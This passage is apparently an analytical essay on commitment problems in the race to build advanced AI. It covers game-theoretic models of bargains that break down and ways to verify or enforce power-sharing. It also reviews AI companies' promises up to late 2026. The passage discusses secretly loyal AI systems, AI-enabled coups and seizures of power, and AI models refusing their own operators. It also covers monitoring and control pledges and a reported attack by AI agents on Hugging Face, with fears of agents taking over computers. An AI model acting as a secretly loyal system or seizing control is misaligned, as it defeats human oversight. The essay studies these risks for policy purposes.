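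A leader who later wanted to seize power, as Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk might, could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that this would be difficult if other powerful people had come to rely on the safeguards, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

Defining what the AI should refuse is harder. Some ways of dismantling a democracy are legal at each step, and helping a politician with his strategy is normally harmless. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and the AI would have to choose between them. An AI that refuses its commander because it has judged him to be a usurper is also acting against its operator's wishes, which is what people fear when they worry about losing control of AI. An AI that can only refuse is safer than one that may also act to stop the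 commander, but if an army is made up of AIs that can refuse, a mistaken refusal could lose a war.

Contracts have proved a weak restraint on governments. In 2025 Forethought hoped that terms of service would limit them, since a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed that a government can punish the supplier and turn to another.

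A selfish ruler would more readily accept Forethought's recommendation that armies develop their AI with systems from several independent developers. Suppose he has three systems of equal strength, each with a 10 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone else, and any two can defeat the third. He loses power only if at least two betray him, a probability of about 3 per cent. This arrangement also gives the public some protection from a coup by a developer. But if all three systems obey the ruler without question, he can use them against the public as easily as he could use one. The rule that each system must also refuse unlawful orders protects the public from him, but he has a selfish reason to accept it only if he thinks someone else may soon be giving the orders.

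## Whether a bargain survives once the winner is known

A ruler who expects to lose command of his army may sincerely agree that its AI systems should refuse unlawful orders. If he keeps command after all, the rule no longer benefits him, and he may have the power to retrain the systems. A commitment problem arises when a bargain that everyone would prefer fails because one party will later be able and willing to break it. The others can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign.

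### Why a growing power cannot promise restraint

War destroys wealth, so two states could in principle always find a division that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that each hides its strength or resolve to get better terms. Another is that neither can trust the other to keep to the terms, even when both know all the facts. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly would not help, because a gunslinger killed after trusting the other cannot retaliate.

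Fearon thinks expected shifts in power have mattered more in practice than the temptation to strike first. Suppose a country's chance of winning a war against its neighbour will rise from 40 to 80 per cent next year, and that a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Today both would prefer an equal division to war, since the rising country can expect only 32 per cent from fighting and the neighbour 48 per cent. A year later the rising country could expect 64 per cent from a war, so it would demand that much and leave the neighbour 36. If the neighbour cares enough about later years, it attacks now to avoid having to accept those terms, even if it expects no invasion. This can happen without either country lying, changing its mind or misjudging the odds.

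*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of conflict, including surprise attacks, coups and civil wars, to the same mechanism. Bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus from a deal, measured here against what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, any shift above 25 percentage points would be enough. If war destroyed half of everything, no shift would be large enough.

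However, AI could make power less destructive to use as well as shift who holds it. A company head whose systems could lock out his colleagues overnight would destroy very little by doing so. If using power destroyed only 1 per cent of what is at stake, a shift in power of about one percentage point would be enough to break a bargain. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems, more than hidden information, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

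### Institutions as promises

Inside a country, people can try to solve the problem by changing who will make later decisions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea to explain why some elites extended the vote. A rich elite that faces a revolt can offer to share its wealth, but the poor know that it will stop sharing once the threat has passed. If the poor have the vote, they can enforce the promise themselves.

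Acemoglu and Robinson also showed how an elite can escape such a promise. *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions* distinguishes de jure power, which comes from political institutions, from de facto power, which comes from things like lobbying and paramilitaries. An elite that loses de jure power can spend more on de facto power and keep the economic rules it wants. After the American Civil War, for example, Southern planters lost their slaves but kept cheap labour through violence and laws that stopped Black citizens from voting.

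A charter that gave the losing side half the seats on an AI project's board would provide only de jure power. As in Meng's account of dictatorships, the losers would also need to control something the winner could not do without.

### How much turnover a fair split needs

In a small model, whether a bargain survives depends heavily on whether the winner expects to stay in power. Each year there is a prize of 1 unit, and whichever of two factions is in power decides who gets it. The factions have agreed to split it equally, but nobody can enforce the agreement. If the faction in power takes the whole prize, cooperation ends, and in every later year whichever faction is in power takes everything.

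The persistence of power, *s*, is the chance that whoever holds power in one period still holds it in the next. Each faction values a share at its square root and counts next year's value at 0.9 of this year's (the discount factor). Sharing equally for ever is therefore worth √0.5 / (1 − 0.9), or about 7.07.

Let *V* be the value of holding power after cooperation has ended, and *L* the value of being out of power:

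*V* = 1 + 0.9[*sV* + (1 − *s*)*L*]

*L* = 0.9[*sL* + (1 − *s*)*V*]

Adding the two equations gives *V* + *L* = 10. Subtracting one from the other gives *V* − *L* = 1 / (1 − 0.9(2*s* − 1)). Taking everything is therefore worth:

*V* = 5 + 0.5 / (1 − 0.9(2*s* − 1))

The faction in power keeps to the equal split only if *V* is at most 7.07, which requires *s* to be below about 92 per cent. At that limit, a faction that gains power keeps it for about 13 years on average.

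| Chance of keeping power each year | Value of taking everything | Most equal split that lasts (in power / out of power) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.50 | 50 / 50 |
| 80% | 6.09 | 50 / 50 |
| 90% | 6.79 | 50 / 50 |
| 95% | 7.63 | 68 / 32 |
| 97% | 8.25 | 83 / 17 |
| 99% | 9.24 | 97 / 3 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 100 / 0 |

Above 92 per cent, some agreement can still last, but it has to give the faction in power more and more. So a winner who is almost sure of staying in power may keep a bargain that leaves the loser very little.

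The limit depends on how patient the factions are. With a discount factor of 0.8, the equal split fails above 82 per cent, and with 0.95 it fails above 96 per cent. The factions' attitude to risk matters even more. With the logarithmic utility in Forethought's example, the equal split lasts up to about 99 per cent. With linear utility it never lasts, because the faction in power always gains by taking everything.

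The model simplifies one by Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, in which two parties divide a fixed prize every period and their strength varies over time. In their model, a party's share depends on its recent history as well as its present strength. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, studied a version with several groups that also decide how much to work. They compared the best outcomes the groups could sustain without binding promises, and found that efficient sharing is possible in more cases when power changes hands more often.

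Acemoglu and colleagues dispute a common view, which they trace to the economists Mancur Olson and Martin McGuire, that a secure ruler governs better because he will be there to enjoy the results. They argue that a group can be rewarded for good behaviour after it leaves power, so it does not need to stay in office to benefit. A longer expected stay mainly raises the value of breaking the bargain. They also found that more persistent power can harm the group that holds it, because its successor will be harder to restrain and the group will have to give up more after it falls.

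These results show only that cooperation is possible, so even groups that often change places may fail to cooperate. Acemoglu and colleagues also take the pattern of turnover as given and assume that every group can eventually return to power. A controller of advanced AI, however, might end turnover altogether by seizing power. Suppose power has an 80 per cent chance of staying in the same hands while the factions share, but taking everything would raise that chance to 99 per cent. Taking everything would then be worth 9.24 instead of 6.09, and the equal split would collapse. AI companies have often overtaken one another, but whether they would keep a bargain depends on how easily the others could recover if one broke it.

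Legal protection for the weaker side can also lead to less compromise. According to *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of Dixit, Grossman and Gul's study, supermajority rules can do this even though they are meant to constrain the use of power. In the two-faction model, one possible reason is that a faction with a guaranteed share has less to lose by breaking the bargain. If a law guaranteed the faction out of power 10 per cent of each year's prize even after cooperation ended, the equal split would fail above 82 per cent persistence instead of 92. At 99 per cent persistence, the guarantee would still help the loser, who would otherwise get less than 3 per cent.

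### Growing at the same pace

Forethought suggests several ways two great powers might hold each other to a deal. They could agree to grow in step, so that neither got far enough ahead to defeat the other, and answer small violations with small retaliation. This works only if each can see what the other is building, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about later years, which officials close to leaving office may not. Cold War arms treaties worked similarly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable to retaliation and had less to gain from cheating.

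But small differences in growth add up. If two sides start equal and one's strength grows by 30 per cent a year and the other's by 25 per cent, the faster side will be 48 per cent stronger after ten years. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* finds that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war, so the powers would have to keep correcting the drift. They might also fail to notice it, since satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect a better training method. Forethought warns that a state could secretly accumulate the technologies it needed to break away.

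The powers could also agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. If they extended a twenty-year agreement every five years, it would never come close to expiring, which could avoid a race before the renewal date. Renegotiation also works better when each step is small. Powell discusses a result of Fearon's about territory that makes its owner stronger, such as a mountain pass. If power shifts smoothly as land changes hands, the side losing land prefers each small concession to war, but if one concession would cause a sudden jump in power, that side may fight rather than concede.

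By this reasoning, rivals could transfer computing power to each other gradually. A model that could take over most AI research would be more like the mountain pass, because the side that receives a copy might suddenly become much stronger.

### Machines that hold their owners to the terms

A government could also give some of its power to AI systems that would carry out the agreement even if the government later wanted to break it. The systems might retaliate if the other side cheated, even when retaliation no longer helped anyone, or damage their own country's assets if its government cheated. Forethought compares this with Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear response after an attack, but expects that AI could match its response to the size of the violation.

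In the two-faction model, such a system would not need to be very destructive. Even a faction certain of keeping power forever would accept the equal split if breaking it meant losing everything for the next four years, though three years would not be quite enough.

Each side would have to verify what the other's system would do, and could not rely on watching it, because it might never have to act. The owner might also build a second set of weapons outside the system's control. Breaking the agreement would get easier over time, because the enforcing system would date from the signing and the owner would attack it with newer AI. If the system improved itself to keep up, inspectors would have to verify it from scratch after every change.

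A system that its owner cannot override is also dangerous when it makes a mistake. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of retaliating by mistake, the chance of it doing so at least once in fifty years would be about 40 per cent.

The United States and China could build an impartial military force together, commanded by AI systems that followed the agreement, instead of restraining themselves separately. No such world police has been feasible before, because whoever captured a force strong enough to restrain great powers would rule everyone. Forethought thinks AI could make one feasible if both sides designed the AI systems' motives together and could check that nobody had altered them.

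The force would need to be stronger than either country, so if its AI misread the agreement, neither country could correct it alone, and perhaps not even together. Whichever country was ahead could also withdraw before the force was ready, so the commitment problem would remain unsolved while the force was being built.

A milder version is for the two powers to merge functions until each depends on the other, as European Union members did with trade and, in many cases, currency. Britain left in 2020 despite the cost. Leaving was easier because it had kept its own currency, and it would be easier still for a country whose AI could quickly replace whatever its partner supplied.

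### Chips that report on themselves

Most of these arrangements require each side to know what the other is doing with its computers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders how the owner had used the chip, or block uses that an agreement forbids.

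Rivals would first have to trust the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each make a processor for the chip, which would work only when both processors gave the same output. A hidden flaw in one would then be useless without the same flaw in the other. The blocs would also have to watch the factories, register existing chips and search for secret data centres.

The inspectors need not catch every violation. Suppose a party that cheats wins the whole prize for ever if it succeeds and loses everything if it is caught. It would keep to an equal split if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 29 per cent with the square-root curve, 8 per cent with the logarithmic curve, or 50 per cent with linear utility.

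These thresholds suit some violations better than others. Aarne and Petrie's checks include testing one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. This would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance with 100 compromised devices and 0.1 per cent with one. A state would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model, but it might need only one to steal an existing model from the protected system. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other safeguards, including randomly assigning chips to customers and using national intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

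States also have to detect cheating early. Aarne and Petrie expect other states to deter cheating through retaliation, but once a cheater has a decisive advantage, its victims may be unable to respond even if they know exactly what it did.

A ban on developing more powerful AI would leave the parties with less to gain by cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some 2025 models had already passed, and require monitoring above 10²². Any group of more than 16 leading AI chips of that period would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

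A ban on building the decisive system would remove the need for anyone to promise to share its benefits. But the parties would have to keep the ban for as long as the dangers remained, possibly decades, while better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

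### Keeping the follower in the race

If verification fails, the follower's best protection is to remain able to catch up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) explains why a leader cannot simply pay a follower to stay out. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the follower foresees this. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing.

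Sharing technology avoids both difficulties, because a follower that receives the leader's discoveries can go back to racing if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, the bargain can survive even without perfect monitoring. When the rewards for finishing first are high, though, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower far behind can't make a real threat, while one that is nearly level may presumably prefer its chance of winning.

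*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the new one the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader can share one without losing it. But the paper argues that a promise to share is not credible on its own, because a country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. The countries would also split the computing power used to run the models about equally, because equal access to a model means little if one country can run 10,000 times as many copies.

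If the partnership ended, both countries would keep its latest model and could start again nearly level, which is an advantage over a promise of future payments. But a secret national laboratory could start from everything the joint one had learned and add its own discoveries, and the returning researchers could help. The joint laboratory would make it harder to hide talented researchers, but inspectors would still have to look for other projects.

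Dividing the computers matters more than dividing the models, since the country with more chips would pull ahead after a split. An equal split would require the United States to give up the advantage that its export controls protect. If it felt sure of its lead, it would have little selfish reason to do so unless it feared war or loss of control of the AI. An equal split could also leave other countries facing two equally powerful states with a common interest in keeping everyone else out.

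### Binding people before they understand the stakes

An agreement strong enough to restrain a future winner would also be hard to correct if it was a mistake. Forethought treats this as the main objection to early deals. The worry is that people might make an unwise deal because they do not understand what they are giving up. For similar reasons, the law does not let children sign long-term employment contracts. A deal can be wise even if the winner would have done better without it, just as it can be wise to insure a house that never burns.

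In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and did not understand shares, so they sold almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake with AI wealth could be worse if people could no longer earn money by working. Governments could make such mistakes too, especially if officials relied on AI advice they could not judge.

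Forethought proposes safeguards, such as tests of whether people understand a deal, limits on how much they can commit, and ways to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise. A right to cancel is risky for rivals. If the winner can use it alone, the loser has no protection, and if both must consent, the loser will refuse whenever the agreement favours him. Forethought suggests letting a future AI model, chosen in advance, decide whether the original deal was badly conceived, but the winner might control that model by then.

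Refusing to bind anyone can also close off options, because without an agreement one side may win and impose its own mistakes permanently. An agreement that only prevents either side from dominating the other would leave both free to change their minds about nearly everything else. Forethought considers power-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal, but also the hardest to achieve.

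A promise that the winner would hand over just 10 per cent would reduce both dangers. If the two sides in Forethought's contest for 10,000 units made this deal at even odds and with logarithmic utility, each would value its prospects at about 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal. The promise would also be easier to keep. In the two-faction model, a split of 90 to 10 lasts until the chance of keeping power reaches about 98 per cent. But the winner would still hold nine tenths of the resources, and if its chance of keeping power rose above that level, the loser would have little with which to defend its tenth.

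## What companies and governments promised while their position was uncertain

AI companies have been promising since 2018 to behave well if they win, and these promises provide a rough test of the natural veil. If companies make them because they fear losing, the promises should bind rivals as well as themselves, and should weaken as a company's position becomes more secure.

### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

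OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board predicting that OpenAI would fail against Google. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The typical trigger it gave was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

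OpenAI was so far behind that it gave up little by promising this help. No rival owed it the same help, and OpenAI alone would decide which rivals were careful enough to deserve it. It has never announced that any rival qualified. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for a market in which many companies can succeed, and do not mention the promise.

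In 2019 OpenAI set up a business that could take investors' money, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company, with a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over fifteen years.

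The exchange had mixed effects for the public. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount. They would take the first $1 trillion, and the non-profit would get everything after that.

| Value of the company | Non-profit's share under the cap | Non-profit's share at a fixed 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
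| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The fixed share is better for the public if OpenAI does fairly well, but the cap is much better if OpenAI wins overwhelmingly, the outcome the veil argument is about. In May 2025 Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many successful companies. OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to drop the cap, since investors had made part of their money conditional on a new structure.

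### The Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He suggested that companies could adopt it early by promising to share annual profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars. The promise would cost almost nothing when made, because hardly any company could expect to earn that much. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea into a proposed contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

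Suppose a company would earn $3 trillion a year if it won the race, and it promises to give away all annual profit above $1 trillion. The promise costs it $200 million a year on average if its chance of winning is 1 in 10,000, and $1 trillion a year if its chance is even. Bostrom's reasoning therefore gives companies as good a reason to refuse later as to sign early.

A windfall clause does not give a selfish owner much protection. If a rival won and divided $2 trillion a year equally among everyone on Earth, the owner of the losing company would get about $240 a year. An owner who wanted insurance against losing would ask for a much larger share for the losing companies. The clause makes more sense as generosity or as a way to earn public trust. No leading developer is known to have signed one.

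### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

In September 2023, when Anthropic was a young company trailing OpenAI, it publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would gain the power to appoint most of the board in stages. Of the promises on record, this one takes the most power from the people who made it, because a board chosen by the trustees could dismiss the founders. But it would not help the founders if OpenAI or Google won the race to build advanced AI. OpenAI's directors failed to prevail over their company's staff and investors in 2023, and no publicly known dispute has tested whether Anthropic's trustees could.

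In the same month, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

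The old promise applied whether Anthropic was ahead or behind, while the new policy mostly leaves it free to continue when it is behind or only just ahead. Since the top model has typically stayed first for about seven weeks, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. The change fits a company that found a one-sided promise harder to keep once it saw a real chance of losing and had no assurance that anyone else would stop.

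### Models that refuse their own makers

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a document that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. Under it, Claude must never help a person or group seize illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Anthropic counts itself among the groups that might try this, and it wants Claude to refuse even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier or official might.

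Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gain it by a fair process, whether they still answer to courts, elections and a free press, and whether they act openly. OpenAI's equivalent guidance, the Model Spec, forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance or for weakening people's participation in civic life. OpenAI applies these limits to all deployments of its models, which should include its own.

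These rules come closer than the earlier promises to what a selfish controller would want if they didn't know whether they would stay in control. If both companies' models refuse to help with a coup, the head of each company has some protection from the other. But either company can rewrite its rules or train a model without them, and the other might not find out. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but some of the company's specialized models do not fully follow it. Anthropic's refusal to drop two related limits led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

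### Letting outsiders watch

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a way to check such promises, and he set out its three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and the United States would then seek coordination with rivals such as China. He linked the plan to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, but an open letter alone gives nobody the power to hold its signatories to it.

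He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over computers across the whole internet.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began work inside the company in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove certain details, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI has promised a similar approach,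 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Evaluators cannot force a company to keep its promises, but they can tell others when it breaks them. That addresses part of the commitment problem, because rivals could promise to limit themselves without relying on one another's honesty. The arrangement would work much better if every leading developer had evaluators inside it, but so far only some are known to.

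### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or founders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
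- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

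The accord is impartial among the six companies in the sense that it gave them all the same duties when none of them knew which would be ahead a year later. The president took on no duties. The accord protects people against a badly controlled model, but a company that obeyed all four layers could still use a well-controlled one to dominate everybody else.

### Two statements on one day

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Regulators could block a dangerous model. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

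Anthropic began with milder versions of its own. It postponed the start of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Smaller research projects continue during the pre-training delay, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, so Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

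A compulsory wait would allow more time for safety work, but it would not make the race fairer. If automated research triples each company's pace in turn, a seven-week head start grows to about five months of progress. A 90-day wait for both companies would only delay that by three months.

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that assigned every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

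A cap on capability could protect losers as well as guard against loss of control, since no winner could get too far beyond what other people understand. Altman and Brockman also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that no company should be the sole winner. A rival unsure of winning would ask for similar terms. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories.

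| Promise | Made | Maker's position then | Whom it protects | Who can enforce it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for a safer rival | 2018 | Far behind Google | Careful rivals, the public | OpenAI alone | No announced use |
| Profit cap | 2019 | Short of money | The non-profit's beneficiaries | The non-profit's board | Gone since October 2025 |
| Windfall Clause | 2020, as a proposal | No maker yet | Everyone | Courts, if a company signs | No known leading signatory |
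| Anthropic's trust | 2023 | Behind OpenAI | The public | Trustees, subject to a large shareholder majority | No known test in a dispute |
| Pledge to pause | 2023 | Behind OpenAI | The public | Anthropic alone | Gone since February 2026 |
| Model rules against seizing power | 2025–26 | In a close race | The public, rivals | The company that trains the model | In force, but easy to rewrite |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | In a close race | The public, rivals | METR can publish but not compel | At work in Anthropic |
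| White House accord | September 2026 | In a close race | Customers, the public | Nobody | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | November 2026 | In a close race | The public, rivals | Anthropic alone | Delay lasts until at least January |
| Limits on superintelligence | November 2026 | In a close race | Everyone | Nobody yet | A proposal |

### Who agreed and who held back

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four executives who came to the White House in September but did not sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir. This is little evidence of how secure they felt, because AMD and Palantir are not leading model developers and nobody reported that any of the four had refused. Microsoft's leaders later joined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google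 DeepMind in asking for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes a report by Axios.

Trump is a clearer case. When he signed the accord, he said of superintelligence, "You're going to have a winner and a loser", and added that there would probably be no second place. Someone who believed that and doubted he would win should want strong protection for the loser. Trump believes the United States is ahead, and he has accepted no binding limits. This fits the theory, though he also dislikes regulation and might have refused them anyway.

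Amodei wants one law for all American developers, whichever of them is ahead, but he also supports three bills that would tighten controls on exports of AI technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Any uncertainty he has about OpenAI has not led him to seek terms with China that he would accept if he were in China's position.

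### Other reasons to promise

Conviction explains the one-sided promises better than self-interest does. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Altman said that wanting limits was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Some promises have also weakened a company's competitive position. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei said this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. However, conviction has had limits, since both companies have dropped promises that made it harder to raise money or keep up with rivals.

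Amodei says that reputation matters too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits praise the practices to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression.

The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches is harsher about the November delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was postponing pre-training for more than a month. Nobody outside the company can check the original date, and new Claude models reached customers on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but the essay may not have been the reason, because an index was adding the stock at the time.

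A company that expects regulation has reason to help write it. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, and there was a new federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). These events could explain the timing of the November statements, but not why Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, before the elections.

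David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, the use of regulation to hold back competitors. A costly audit would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. But the companies also have a less sinister interest in common rules. OpenAI says it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether others met similar standards. Amodei describes a six-week delay as very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that made everyone wait would spare a cautious company that disadvantage, whether or not its executives worried about who would eventually hold power.

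None of these explanations rules out uncertainty about their own position as a motive for the companies and governments. Altman and Brockman do not mention fear for their own positions, but few executives would give that as their reason in public. All the promises also date from years when no company had a secure lead, so they can't be compared with promises made by a secure developer. The profit cap, which would have burdened its maker most after an outright victory, lasted about six years, and the pledge to pause, which would have burdened its maker most in a close race, lasted less than three.
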